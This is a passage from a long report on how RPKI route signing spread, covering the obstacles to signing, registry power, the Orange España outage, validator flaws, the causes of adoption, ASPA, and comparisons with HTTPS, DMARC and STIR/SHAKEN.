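The case for checking has since become stronger. Li, Wan and Chung (2026), in *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes*, counted 6,802 invalid prefixes on 1 July 2024. That was 0.6% of all announced prefixes, close to the share in 2016, but only about 1% of those with ROAs. For each route it dropped, a network that checked could protect about 12 correctly signed routes in 2016 and nearly 90 in 2024. APNIC's figure for February 2026 is less favourable, at 2.0% of IPv4 routes, or about 3% of those with ROAs. Schulmann and Zhao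 repeat an estimate that 8% to 10% of ROAs remain invalid, which fits neither count.

Most of the routes that networks drop as invalid are still legitimate. Li and colleagues attribute 96.9% of the invalid prefixes they saw over 18 months to misconfiguration, while Schulmann and Zhao estimate that about 79% of invalid routes on a given day are benign. But few of these errors now cut anyone off. Only 3.1% of the invalid prefixes that Li and colleagues tested were unreachable from at least one measurement point, because most had another route. Traffic that takes another route may also bypass the services that should have filtered out attacks.

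### Addresses lent to others

Signing is harder for a company that has lent out some of its addresses. *Removing Barriers to RPKI Adoption* (Testart, 2026) gives the example of Allstream, which holds 208.186.48.0/20. AS 21541 announces the whole block, but AS 21542 and AS 21543 each announce a /24 inside it, and a second company, 101Netlink, is involved. If Allstream signed a ROA only for the /20, both /24s would become invalid, so it needs three ROAs and should publish those for the /24s first. Colocation America needs seven for a single /21.

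In France, Orange signed a ROA that named its own AS for 194.2.0.0/15, although the food company Danone and the games company Ubisoft were announcing parts of the block from theirs. Neither customer had a ROA, so Orange's made their routes invalid. In data from 2016, about 90% of unsigned prefixes could be signed without this problem. The rest made up a large share of the address space because they included the big blocks of some of the largest carriers. A carrier could avoid waiting for its customers by announcing only the pieces it used itself, but Gilad and colleagues calculated that this would enlarge routing tables by 26% if everyone did it. They instead proposed a ROA that would let any AS announce a lent block until the customer signed its own ROA.

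Customers may also have to wait for their address supplier, because a certificate for part of a block requires a certificate for the whole block. In 2016 Level 3 had not obtained a certificate for 8.0.0.0/8, so more than 500 organisations with addresses from that block, including Twitter, LinkedIn and eBay, could not sign for those addresses.

This problem has lasted longer than most others among the large carriers. In *ru-RPKI-ready*, Gouda, Fontugne and Testart (2025) found that some Tier 1 carriers still had ROAs for less than 20% of their address space in April 2025, and had lent out much of that space. The carriers' engineers confirmed that coordinating with customers slowed them down. Some contracts required the customer to request the ROA, so a carrier could be waiting for a request that the customer did not know it had to make.

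IPv4 addresses are scarce, and many companies lease them, often through a broker. The owner still controls the ROA, so the tenant has to ask for its AS to be added, typically by email or phone. Five of the eight brokers that Li and colleagues interviewed did not monitor ROAs automatically, and errors that involved brokers took two to five times as long to fix as internal ones. Tenants also suffer most from these errors. CableLabs' *Exploring the Hidden Causes and Security Risks of RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* (2026) explains that even if traffic can still reach the owner by another route, the owner may not pass it on to the tenant.

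Some companies had a commercial reason to hold back. *RiPKI* (2014), a study of popular websites, reports that a ROA can reveal business arrangements a company would prefer to keep private. If a company authorizes a backup provider in a ROA, anyone can see it immediately, whereas ordinary routing data would show the arrangement only once the company used the backup.

### Old allocations and missing contracts

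Organisations that received addresses before the registries existed often have no contract with a registry. Most of these old allocations went to US organisations, many of them in education, research and technology, which have used the addresses for years without paying fees. ARIN requires them to sign a registration agreement before they can issue ROAs. *The Role of RIRs in RPKI Adoption* (Testart and Wolff, 2025) reports that 12,382 organisations with such addresses had not signed as of August 2025.

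Testart and Wolff interviewed 13 network engineers, mostly in North America, who had worked on adoption in their own organisations. One had been negotiating with ARIN for at least a year because the agreement would give the registry new rights over the organisation's addresses. Until that was settled, the organisation was "not really doing any" ROAs. When a customer abroad needed one by law, the engineer gave the customer addresses from a different pool already under contract. Lawyers at another organisation saw no problem, since it already had contracts with ARIN.

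For years, ARIN also required networks that wanted to check routes to accept contract terms, including a promise to indemnify the registry, before they could download its root key. A network that refused could not verify ARIN's ROAs and had to treat the routes those ROAs covered as "not found".

The terms have become easier for holders of old allocations. ARIN negotiated changes to the agreement with many of them, and in 2022 it offered a flat fee of $200 to those that signed, however many addresses they held. The offer ended in 2023. One engineer campaigned to tell smaller networks about the deadline and reported that they signed at 20 times the rate ARIN saw among holders in general.

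Contracts explain only part of the gap. According to Gouda and colleagues, old allocations without a certificate made up about 4% of unsigned IPv4 prefixes in April 2025, while organisations that had signed ARIN's agreement but never switched the service on held 16.6%. Counting prefixes understates the effect of contracts, though, because some of the old blocks are very large. US federal bodies, including the Department of Defense, held many of the largest prefixes without certificates and had not signed the agreement.

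### Lost passwords and missing colleagues

Much of what the engineers described were routine administrative problems. At some small networks, nobody could log into the ARIN account because the person who once managed it had left. Recovering the account took paperwork and a fee, and even a small fee could be a problem for a public institution. Large organisations had addresses spread over many departments and no complete list of them. One engineer was using home-made scripts to reconstruct the list from registry files and routing tables.

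Adoption also required cooperation from people who had never heard of RPKI. In one company, the networking team knew how it routed each address block, but only the client-facing team knew which customers used each one. The two teams had to work together to avoid an outage, but only the networking team went to the conferences where people discussed RPKI. One engineer had to reassure technical colleagues that checking routes would not disconnect customers. Managers were hard to persuade because there is little to see when protection works, a difficulty one participant described as "proving the negative".

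These accounts come from people who were already pushing for adoption and were recruited through industry contacts and security events. They are good evidence of what slows a willing organisation, but not of why others never start. One participant wondered how to reach "Joe's Bait & Tackle Internet service", whose staff would not know operators' meetings exist.

### Who had not signed by 2025?

Gouda and colleagues approached that question with a framework from research on how new products spread. In this framework, an organisation becomes aware of a technology, forms an opinion of it, plans how to use it, puts it into practice, and then decides whether to keep it. Opinions are hard to measure from outside, but issuing a ROA shows that an organisation is at least aware of RPKI.

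By early 2025, 49.3% of organisations with addresses directly from a registry had issued at least one ROA, and 44.9% had covered all their address space, or about nine in ten of those that had started. *Identifying Current Barriers in RPKI Adoption* (Testart, Wolff and colleagues, 2024) found a similar split among networks every year from 2019, with most having ROAs for nearly all their addresses or almost none. Issuing the first ROA seems to be the main obstacle for most organisations. The obstacle was greatest for those whose business is not the internet. Universities and other academic networks had ROAs for 27% of their IPv4 prefixes and government networks for 21%, compared with 79% for internet providers.

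The researchers then sorted the unsigned IPv4 prefixes by how much work it would take to create a ROA for each. A prefix counted as simple if it already had a certificate, contained no smaller announced block, and was not on loan to a customer.

| Situation on 1 April 2025 | Share of unsigned IPv4 prefixes |
|---|---|
| No certificate yet | 27.2% |
| Certificate exists, but other announcements or customers complicate signing | 25.4% |
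| Simple, and the holder had no ROAs in the past year | 27.3% |
| Simple, and the holder had ROAs for other prefixes in the past year | 20.1% |

Nearly half of the unsigned prefixes thus had none of the obstacles visible in routing and registry data. This probably overestimates the easy cases, because a company may have private arrangements, such as emergency protection against attacks, that need their own ROAs. Still, a fifth of the unsigned prefixes belonged to organisations that knew how to sign and faced no visible obstacle, which suggests that signing many of them was not a priority.

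A few large holders mattered most. If the ten organisations with the largest number of simple prefixes had signed them, IPv4 coverage would have risen from 57.3% to 61.2%. Several were Chinese, so China's rapid signing in 2026 probably included some of these prefixes. Some 28,000 organisations with a single prefix each together accounted for only 5.2% of the simple prefixes.

Gouda and colleagues show five networks that had ROAs for much or all of their address space for months or years and then dropped to almost none. The researchers could not tell whether the operators withdrew the ROAs on purpose or let them expire.

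### The power of the registries

Some operators objected to RPKI on principle. In the 2011 dispute over routing economics, Bush named the power it gave to the registries as the main obstacle. A holder cannot choose who issues its certificate, because only the registry or supplier that allocated its addresses can do so. Before RPKI, other networks would keep routing the addresses even if a registry changed its database. Once carriers drop invalid routes, the registry's records can determine whether traffic arrives. A court that wanted a network offline might then send its order to the registry, which may be in another country.

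The validation rules limit this power. Suppose a registry revoked the certificate for 203.0.113.0/24, the example prefix that AS 64496 announces. The holder's ROA would disappear, and the route would become "not found", which networks accept. To cut the holder off, the registry would also have to issue a ROA naming a different AS for the block. An accident is therefore more likely to remove protection than to cause an outage. When a failure lasting several hours caused all of Taiwan's ROAs to expire, Madory saw no disruption to traffic.

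Borrowed addresses are an exception. If a supplier has a ROA for a large block and the ROA for a customer's addresses within that block disappears, the customer's route becomes invalid, as Danone's was. In that case, a registry or supplier could disconnect a network by deleting one record, on purpose or by mistake.

Refusing to sign gives a holder little protection against any of this. The registry's root certificate covers unsigned blocks too, so the registry could issue a hostile ROA for a holder that had never used RPKI. The holder is exposed because other networks check ROAs. Bush's objection is therefore a better argument against enforcement in general than against any one company signing.

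Relying on a single registry causes problems even when the registry doesn't abuse its power. AFRINIC, the African registry, has had governance, financial and legal problems since 2021, and its members face long delays. Gouda and colleagues think this may keep members from signing, and in April 2025 the region had the lowest coverage of any region, at almost 35% of IPv4 address space. African networks cannot move their existing addresses to a better-run registry to get certificates. The effect of distrust is harder to measure. Madory wondered in 2025 whether distrust explained China's coverage of 2.5%, but China signed most of its routes the following year.

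### Orange España and the stolen password

The attack on Orange España on 3 January 2024 showed that someone with no authority could use a registry's power. The hacker logged into the company's RIPE NCC account with a leaked password, "ripeadmin", and made many of its routes invalid. Madory describes the resulting outage as the first in which someone used validation to deny service.

Unlike a hijacker, who needs a network that will pass on a false route, this attacker needed only a web browser. Other networks' defences then rejected the victim's routes. The cryptography worked as intended, since the registry's service signed what the logged-in user requested. Correcting the records would not have restored every route at once, because other networks' caches had to fetch the new data first, which could take hours.

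As with a hostile registry, not signing would probably not have protected the company, because an intruder could have issued its first ROA. A second login step, such as a code from a phone, would have made the leaked password much less useful.

Networks that check could also enforce a new ROA only after it has existed for some time without conflicting with announced routes, as Gilad and colleagues suggested in 2017. The delay was meant to catch honest errors, but it might also have weakened the attack on Orange España, since the altered ROAs were new and contradicted established routes. However, a holder who signs a ROA during a hijack would have to wait for protection. Schulmann and Zhao propose a shared list of invalid routes that are probably harmless, which networks would exempt from filtering. Their system put 52,846 routes on the list in six months. Any hijack listed by mistake would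 get past every network that used the list.

### Flaws in the standards and software

RPKI's complexity gave operators another reason for caution. About 50 standards documents define it, and *The Fault in Our Drafts* (Jacobsen, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) identified 12 flaws in them that had practical effects. The researchers fed about 20 million deliberately altered records to the three main programs that networks use to verify ROAs. Programs that follow the same standard should give the same answer, but these disagreed in 61 ways. The researchers traced 23 of the disagreements to the standards and the other 38 to programs that ignored clear requirements. They also found two bugs that could crash a program.

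In one earlier failure, a vague word disabled protection. The certificate standard forbids any extra "field" without defining the term. Amazon's certificates included the company's name, and the developers of a program called Fort interpreted the rule as forbidding that. Networks that used Fort therefore treated more than 6,000 Amazon prefixes as unsigned. Amazon's routes still worked, so neither side had an obvious reason to notice. Amazon's records no longer cause the problem, but the standard is still ambiguous.

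A similar conflict could affect a whole region. A 2018 standard introduced a less strict way to validate certificates, but one of the three programs does not support it and another supports it only in part. If RIPE NCC adopted this method for its main certificate, networks using either of those two programs would lose every ROA in the region.

Most of these problems are latent. When Jacobsen and colleagues ran the three programs side by side on live data in January 2025, they found only two lasting causes of disagreement. One affected up to five entries and the other 11, out of about 640,000 in the worldwide list. But a holder could trigger one of the latent problems by making a harmless, permitted change to its records.

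In APNIC's *RPKI* (2024), Haya Schulmann, Niklas Vogel and Michael Waidner argue for using RPKI despite having spent years finding such weaknesses. They count at least 53 disclosed vulnerabilities in RPKI software, including some that let an attacker run code on the machine, though developers fixed the large majority quickly. They conclude that RPKI is immature, but so are BGP, which connects the whole internet, and TLS, the encryption that protects websites. They would fix the flaws while RPKI is in use rather than delay adopting it.

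Their case is strongest where RPKI fails open, meaning that networks treat a route as "not found" and accept it when they cannot obtain its ROA. A network that loses access to ROAs is no worse off than if it had never started checking. But an attacker who can block that access can switch off the protection before a hijack. Failing closed would be worse for now, because a network that lost access would eventually drop every route.

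RPKI compares less favourably with having no protection when a failure makes good routes invalid, as at Orange España, or gives attackers a way into the machine that does the checking. A network without RPKI has neither problem in its own equipment, but it accepts every hijack that reaches it. Most of the known software flaws also have fixes that an operator can install without waiting for anyone else.

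## What sped up the adoption of RPKI?

ROAs covered 6.5% of prefixes in 2017 and about two-thirds by July 2026. Several possible causes came close together. According to Schulmann, Vogel and Waidner's *RPKI: Not Perfect But Good Enough* (2024), in 2018 the registries began promoting RPKI and the content delivery company Cloudflare announced full support. AT&T began rejecting invalid routes early in 2019, and by then ARIN let holders create ROAs automatically through a programming interface. But Madory describes signing as growing remarkably steadily over the four years to May 2024, so no single event stands out in the curve. Better evidence about the causes comes from countries that signed at different times, from networks that acted before a supposed cause, and from the engineers involved.

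### Registries that made signing easy

One engineer told Testart and Wolff that before ARIN had a programming interface, a holder creating a ROA had to generate a key pair, send ARIN the public key, sign a block of data and upload it through a web page. ARIN wanted proof of who had made the request, in case the holder later denied it. Holders also had to renew their ROAs before they expired. Most registries now renew them automatically, and many holders only fill in a web form. Another engineer said RPKI would have been impossible to deploy without ARIN's programming interface, which was available by 2019.

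The engineers thought RIPE NCC had the best tools. Hermoso's *Asia Pacific RPKI Update* reports that 74.1% of IPv4 routes in RIPE NCC's region were valid in early 2026, compared with 52.5% in ARIN's. The difference in tools can't explain the whole gap, because ARIN's region also has most of the old allocations and the contract disputes that come with them.

Indonesia shows more clearly that a web form was not enough. Its national registry, IDNIC, let members create ROAs through its portal from 2020, but Lumintarjo's *Securing The Indonesia Routing Table* puts coverage at only 1% of routes that November. In 2021 the registry began a campaign of workshops, social media and direct contact with members. It emailed members to warn them that their routes were not secure, and gave them a button to fix a missing or faulty ROA. By the end of the year, coverage had reached 66%. The campaign produced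 3,918 ROAs, of which 3,641 apparently came from direct contact.

The rise may have been less sudden than this suggests, since IDNIC (2025) puts coverage in 2020 at 22%, apparently as a share of IPv4 addresses. Coverage still tripled by that measure in the year of the campaign. The form made signing possible, but most members seem to have used it only after someone asked them to.

### Exchange points that drop invalid routes

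Networks connect at internet exchanges to swap traffic. Many exchanges run a route server, which passes each member's routes to the others so that members don't need a separate session with every network. If the server drops invalid routes, it protects members that don't check routes themselves.

The Indonesian exchange IIX, with 791 connected networks, rejects invalid routes. APNIC (2026) calls the decision a major "forcing function" for signing. But IIX still accepts unsigned routes "for now", so a member could lose traffic because of a faulty ROA but not because it had never created one. Pressure to sign could have come only from the prospect of a stricter rule later, or from IIX's policy of treating valid ROAs as the baseline for trusting new peers.

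The dates also fit this explanation poorly. Lumintarjo appears to date the policy to 2023, when coverage was already about 76%, but justifies it by coverage of 89%, which Indonesia passed only after February 2025. Most of the signing came before either date. Members may have expected enforcement, because IDNIC (2021) was already installing route servers that could use RPKI. APNIC's *Securing Indonesia's Internet* (2025) reports a jump from 66% to 90% in three months of 2025, which would fit enforcement around that time. But the registry's own figure was already 86% that February, so the two series presumably measure different things.

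Exchanges do less to contain false routes than their size suggests. In *Keep Your Friends Close, but Your Routeservers Closer*, Hlavacek, Shulman and colleagues studied five large exchanges whose route servers all dropped invalid routes. Between 27% and 40% of the paths they traced across these exchanges were still invalid, because many members also send routes directly to each other, bypassing the server.

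The researchers then mapped 2,156 networks and removed the links where filtering would stop an invalid route. The largest group still connected contained 2,110 networks when only the route servers filtered, and 1,315 when all the networks they had found to be checking routes did.

### Large carriers, from AT&T to Sparkle

On 11 February 2019, Borkenhagen announced in *AT&T/as7018 now drops invalid prefixes from peers* (2019) that AT&T had stopped accepting invalid routes from its peers. AT&T still accepted them from customers, but was warning those customers that "fewer and fewer networks" would. That evening, Borkenhagen added that AT&T had dropped about 5,000 prefixes, roughly half of which lay inside larger blocks that it could still reach. The other 2,500 or so were the kind of loss that operators in the 2017 survey had feared.

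Other carriers followed over the next seven years. The dates below for Telia, Cogent and NTT come from Cloudflare's *Is BGP Safe Yet?*, Zayo's come from Madory, and Sparkle's comes from Donnini in *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating*.

| Date | Carrier | Change |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | AT&T | Rejects invalid routes from peers |
| 2019 | Telia | Deploys RPKI across its network |
| Early 2020 | Cogent and NTT | Deploy RPKI |
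| 2022 | Zayo | Rejects invalid routes from peers |
| April 2024 | Zayo | Begins rejecting them from customers |
| February 2026 | Sparkle | Begins rejecting invalid routes |

A carrier's filtering was not necessarily complete on its start date. When Zayo began filtering its peers, little changed, because nearly all its big peers were already rejecting invalid routes. Extending the filter to customers had more effect. Tian and colleagues began measuring two months after Sparkle's start date and found it carrying an invalid route from Ecuador, so its filtering also seems to have had gaps.

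Carriers had a commercial reason to check routes, since they are paid to carry traffic and lose it when a hijack sends it elsewhere. Hlavacek and colleagues found that over 27% of networks enforced the check at least partly in 2022, and that providers did so more often than networks without customers. This fits the commercial explanation, but large providers also have more engineers to do the work. One engineer offered more direct evidence, telling Testart and Wolff that a series of hijacks affecting customers had led the company to approve its routing security programme.

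Enforcement may also have persuaded address holders to sign. Snijders (2019), in *AT&T/as7018 now drops invalid prefixes from peers*, expected this because such steps made the benefits of ROAs "more and more tangible". As in the earlier illustration, each network that checks makes signing worth more. But signing rose at much the same pace as one carrier after another joined in, so the only evidence for this effect is timing. There is much stronger evidence that carriers contained false routes. Li, Xu and Chung, in *RScope (or RoVista+)*, found that the highest-ranked networks each protected hundreds of others.

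### Public pressure and demands on peers

On 17 April 2020 Cloudflare launched a public tracker showing which major networks filter invalid routes (Cloudflare, *The Internet is Getting Safer*, 2020). Visitors could also test their own provider. The launch article already listed AT&T, Telia, Cogent and NTT as having deployed RPKI, so the tracker can't explain their decisions. It may have influenced carriers that acted later, but again the only evidence is timing.

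Some operators thought the tracker would do harm. Beecher (2020), in *"Is BGP safe yet?" test*, called it "tremendously irresponsible". The thread also includes a prediction that managers would see RPKI as a Cloudflare project, making it harder to fund at Cloudflare's competitors. The test was also easy to cheat. Gallo (2020), in *Is BGP safe for your ISP?*, passed on a report that some providers were manually blocking Cloudflare's invalid test address, which would let their customers pass the test without protecting them from real hijacks.

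Members of the Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS) programme instead commit voluntarily to good routing practice, but internet providers can meet its requirements without RPKI. Some engineers Testart and Wolff interviewed said they had adopted RPKI while working to join. But Verisign, which runs .com and .net, joined in 2017 and had only recently begun its RPKI work when Hollyman and Siddique described it in *Verisign's Path to RPKI* in 2023. They worried about a circular dependency. All five registries used .net names for their RPKI services, so networks would need Verisign's servers to fetch the records that protected the routes to those servers.

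China Telecom joined MANRS in late 2020, more than five years before China signed most of its routes. Kentik notes that no major leak has involved a Chinese carrier since China Telecom joined, so membership may have improved other safeguards.

Demands by cloud and content companies have the least evidence of speeding up adoption. Feamster suggested in 2011 that the most valuable destinations could require security from everyone connecting to them. Cloudflare signed its own prefixes and checked routes on all its sessions with peers, but these checks exclude only invalid routes and don't require peers to sign anything. IIX's standard for new peers is closer to such a demand, though IIX is an exchange, not a content company.

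### What did governments do?

The US government encouraged RPKI without requiring it, but the prospect of a rule drew attention to routing security in at least two companies. In 2024 the communications regulator, the FCC, proposed that providers report their progress in reducing BGP risks. One engineer told Testart and Wolff that the board "didn't care" about RPKI and would never have discussed it without the FCC's notice. At another company, an FCC inquiry helped make routing security a priority. The interviews don't show how many ROAs followed.

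In September 2024 the White House published a roadmap that encouraged federal agencies to include routing security in their purchasing and staff training. The industry responded with the Communications Sector Coordinating Council's *Deploying Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)* (2025), to which AT&T, Verizon, Google Cloud and Microsoft contributed. Its voluntary guidance advises organisations to list their addresses and the services that depend on them, work out where a hijack would do most damage, and sign those address blocks first. It suggests that one reason companies outside the network industry have been slow to adopt RPKI is that ransomware, fraud and other threats compete for the same staff and money.

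The industry filed this document in the FCC's reporting proceeding in May 2025, when the proposal was still pending. The FCC has since moved away from broad cybersecurity rules. In December 2025 it withdrew a different ruling and its accompanying proposal, arguing that collaboration with carriers and targeted measures worked better than a "one-size-fits-all approach" (FCC, 2025). That decision did not concern the routing proposal, but it makes mandatory reports look less likely.

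Signing in ARIN's region rose by about 10 percentage points in the year to February 2026, compared with about 2 in RIPE NCC's. The US campaign may have contributed to the rise in ARIN's region, but coverage in AFRINIC's region, where the FCC has no authority, rose by about 18 points.

Governments elsewhere have gone further. Testart and Wolff cite a Dutch plan to secure the government's own routing by the end of 2024. A law in an unnamed country led an engineer in their study to sign a ROA for a customer's two address blocks, but the organisation's old allocations stayed unsigned. A binding rule can therefore work quickly, but it may affect only the addresses it covers.

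### How did China sign so quickly?

Between 1 April and 20 July 2026, the number of entries in ROAs from China's national registry, CNNIC, rose from 2,336 to 95,535. According to Kentik, CNNIC published the ROAs for the country's major internet providers, and the number of networks they named rose from 290 to 806. Ten networks accounted for just over half the increase in entries. Nine belong to China Mobile, China Telecom or China Unicom, so decisions at three companies and one registry could cover much of the country.

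Central coordination explains how quickly China adopted RPKI better than it explains when, because the same carriers already dominated the country's internet when RPKI coverage was only 4%. Kentik does not say who ordered the change. South Korea has a far more advanced network than North Korea, but it still had almost no ROAs when the North had signed all its routes. Concentration also carries risk. North Korea has only four IPv4 routes, and a mistake while it was introducing a ROA for them cut off the whole country.

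The new records let networks abroad reject hijacks of Chinese addresses, but they don't show whether Chinese networks reject invalid routes from others. Indonesia had signed about 90% of its routes by October 2025, but only 22% of its networks were checking the routes they received.

### Which causes have the best evidence?

The causes below are ranked by the strength of their evidence, strongest first. There may be strong evidence that a cause sped up signing but little that it sped up checking.

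| Cause | Effect on signing | Effect on checking or on the spread of false routes |
|---|---|---|
| Registries' tools and campaigns, including CNNIC's | Strong: engineers' accounts, Indonesia's campaign, China's records | Little evidence |
| Enforcement by large carriers | Timing only | Strong: direct measurements |
| Enforcement by exchanges | Mostly timing, and much of the signing came first | Strong for members using the route server, weak elsewhere |
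| Government action | A few engineers' accounts and one binding rule | Little evidence |
| Cloudflare's tracker and MANRS | A few engineers' accounts for MANRS | Timing only for the tracker; several big carriers acted before it |
| Demands by content companies | No direct evidence | No direct evidence |

Regional differences strengthen the case that registries sped up adoption. A large carrier that rejects invalid routes does so for addresses everywhere, which gives address holders in South East Asia and East Asia much the same reason to sign. Yet in early 2026, before China's campaign, APNIC put IPv4 coverage at about 92.4% in South East Asia and 31% in East Asia. A more local factor must have determined when networks signed, and the work of national registries is the best-documented candidate.

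The carriers' checks may still have been necessary. A registry that asked its members to sign in 2014 could promise them little protection, because few networks checked routes against the signed records. By 2021, when Indonesia's campaign began, several of the largest carriers were checking.

### ASPA, the second trial

ASPA's adoption could show whether a second kind of record spreads faster once keys and registries are in place. Suppose AS 64496 lists only AS 64500 as a provider in its ASPA record, and a hijacker at AS 64511 announces the forged path 64511, 64496. The hijacker's provider can reject the path because AS 64496 does not list AS 64511 as a provider. Checking paths against ASPA records also catches many route leaks.

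Networks create ASPA records much as they create ROAs, and unlike BGPsec, ASPA doesn't require routers to sign anything. In an annual review for APNIC, Snijders counted 87 networks with a record at the end of 2024 and 556 a year later, or about 0.5% of all networks. The growth came in the year RIPE NCC made the records easy to publish, just as ROA growth followed easier signing, though the first few hundred networks were probably enthusiasts. ARIN's service was fully available by January 2026, and APNIC planned to follow by the end of June.

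The existing system has made ASPA easy to start using, but few networks have adopted it so far. At the end of 2025, ROAs named 52,661 networks, about 95 times as many as had ASPA records. If ASPA grew by the same multiple in 2026 as in 2025, it would still cover only about 3% of networks. This is hard to compare directly with the early years of ROAs, because the usual figure for ROAs counts prefixes, not networks.

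Checking ASPA records is further behind than signing them. In January 2026 the standard was still unfinished, and the IETF group responsible now requires several working implementations before it will publish one. Some open-source routing programs could already check the records, but commercial router makers were still working on it. Networks that sign ASPA records therefore face the same problem as the first holders of ROAs, although signing now costs less and many carriers already run the servers that fetch RPKI data.

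ASPA has the added disadvantage of revealing whom a network buys its connections from, which some companies would rather keep private. At an APNIC meeting in 2026, Jiangou Zhan of Tsinghua University proposed a system that shows these relationships only to the parties that need to verify them.

The attacks on China Mobile give networks a reason to publish ASPA records. The attackers switched to forged paths, which ROAs cannot detect, and a day later Kentik counted more than 20,000 ROA entries for China Mobile's main network. ASPA could expose many of those paths, but only at networks that check the records.

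## Did other internet identity systems follow the same course?

RPKI took 12 years after its standards were finished to cover a majority of IPv4 routes. Several possible causes of its growth coincided, so its history alone can't show which mattered most. Four other systems can be compared with it: HTTPS for websites, DMARC for email, STIR/SHAKEN for telephone calls and DNSSEC for domain names. In each, one party publishes proof about itself or its customer, and a stranger checks it.

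### HTTPS: sixteen slow years, then five fast ones

A website that uses HTTPS encrypts its traffic with TLS and sends each browser a certificate for its domain name. A certificate authority issues the certificate once the site's operator has proved control of the domain, for example by adding a one-off code to its domain records. Netscape released SSL 2.0, an early version of TLS, in 1995. The IETF took over the protocol and renamed it in 1999.

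*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30–45% of page loads in Google's Chrome browser used HTTPS in 2015. The share reached 95–99% by about 2020 and has hardly changed since. If it grew steadily between those years, it passed half in 2016 or 2017, 17 or 18 years after the IETF took over.

HTTPS was therefore slower than RPKI to reach a majority, although sites had much better incentives to adopt it. Huston argues in APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024) that TLS succeeded because the same application bears the burden and gets the benefit. A site accepts a short delay at the start of each connection, and its visitors get encryption and some assurance that they have reached the right place, whether or not other sites use HTTPS. But early adopters got the same benefit in 2005, when most sites did not use HTTPS, so that benefit was not enough to bring about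 wide adoption.

Cost was one obstacle to web encryption, and Huston recalls a period of "exorbitant pricing" for certificates. The non-profit certificate authority Let's Encrypt began issuing them free and automatically in 2015. It issued its millionth certificate in March 2016 and was issuing a million a day by September 2018, according to figures Willison (2025) quotes. Its director, Josh Aas, writes in *A Note from our Executive Director* (2025) that it now serves more than 700 million websites. Aas does not claim all the credit for the spread of encryption. In the same period, browsers were labelling unencrypted pages "Not secure" and search engines were favouring encrypted ones, so the timing does not show how much free certificates contributed.

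Browsers could have refused unencrypted sites, but they held back until few were left. Chrome added an optional warning in 2022. In October 2025, Thompson and colleagues announced that a year later Chrome would by default ask permission before a user's first visit to any public site without HTTPS. They wrote that high HTTPS adoption made this possible. Users can still click through the warnings, and in a trial the median user saw less than one a week.

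Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses such as 192.168.0.1, which thousands of home routers share. No single party owns such an address, so no certificate authority can verify its owner. Excluding these private sites raises the HTTPS share on Linux from 84% to nearly 97%.

An HTTPS certificate proves that its owner controls a domain name, but not that the owner is honest. A fraudulent shop can get a genuine certificate for its own domain, and the Virtualizor attacker got one for someone else's domain by hijacking a route.

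### DMARC: a rule from the mailbox providers

Ordinary email lets a sender put any address in the "From" line. To prevent this, a domain's owner can publish a list of servers allowed to send its mail (SPF) and a key for verifying the signatures on its messages (DKIM). DMARC, which the IETF published in 2015, links these checks to the address the reader sees. It also lets the owner tell mailbox providers whether to reject a message that fails, quarantine it, or take no action. Like a ROA, a strict DMARC record lets the recipient reject forgeries of one organisation's name without refusing mail from organisations that have published nothing.

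Few domain owners adopted DMARC voluntarily. According to measurements collected in *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), 0.5% of the million most popular domains used it in 2014 and 5.1% in 2018. US federal agencies moved much faster because a 2017 order gave them a year to adopt it and required them to progress to a "reject" policy. Their adoption rose from about 14% to over 91% within 18 months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026).

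Google had no authority over senders, but it could refuse to deliver their mail. In 2022 it began requiring some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail. It then announced stricter rules for anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses (Kumaran, 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*). Yahoo backed the same requirements, which took effect from February 2024. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that, by Google's count, Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024.

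That drop does not measure adoption, because a provider that blocks unauthenticated mail will deliver less of it even if no sender changes anything. Valimail, which sells email authentication services, offers more direct evidence. It saw 2.5 million domains newly publish authentication or DMARC records in the first 60 days of 2024.

But Google required bulk senders only to have a DMARC record with the policy "none", according to the Google guidance quoted in Sophos' *Understanding Gmail and Yahoo DMARC requirements*. That policy asks mailbox providers to take no action against forgeries. In March 2026, *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) examined 129 organisations and found that 29% had no DMARC record and 31% had one set to "none". About seven in ten had therefore adopted DMARC, yet an attacker could still forge mail from 60% of the 129. These organisations represent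 one industry in one country, but companies elsewhere also have reason to be cautious about switching to "reject". A company that does so can lose its own mail if it has forgotten a supplier that sends invoices or newsletters in its name, much as Orange's ROA invalidated Danone's route.

### STIR/SHAKEN: signed calls that nobody wanted

Telephone callers can fake their numbers too. Under STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's phone company signs the number and adds a grade of A, B or C, and the recipient's phone company verifies the signature. An A means the signing company knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer only. A C means it vouches for neither, and calls from abroad usually get this grade.

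The US industry set up the framework in 2018, according to STI-GA's *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026). Congress then required it by law, and the FCC told carriers to start using it by 30 June 2021, the date given in *Fighting Voice Spam with a Virtual Assistant Prototype* (2020). Five years after that deadline, only 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), and that was the highest share it had recorded. Calls with an A made up 33.8% of the total, up from 30.1% in December 2025. The figures come from hundreds of phone companies that use TransNexus software, so they may not represent the whole market.

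Old equipment explains much of the shortfall. The signature travels only over internet-based phone networks, so a call loses it when it crosses an older circuit. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) calls this the "partial deployment problem", and the same problem held back BGPsec. According to GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026), carriers signed 85% of the traffic exchanged between the largest US companies in 2025, but only 17.5% of that between smaller ones. TransNexus suspects that some companies deliberately send calls over old circuits to hide who signed them.

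Signing has not clearly reduced unwanted calls. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) reports a record 5.5 billion automated calls in October 2022, after the mandate. The call-blocking company YouMail estimates that the annual total stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for five years, with 52.5 billion in 2025 (Telecompetitor, *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*). The total for the 12 months to July 2026 was lower, at 48.7 billion, though July was the busiest month in a year (ConsumerAffairs, *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July*, 2026). Only about half of July's calls were telemarketing or suspected scams. The rest would include calls such as appointment reminders.

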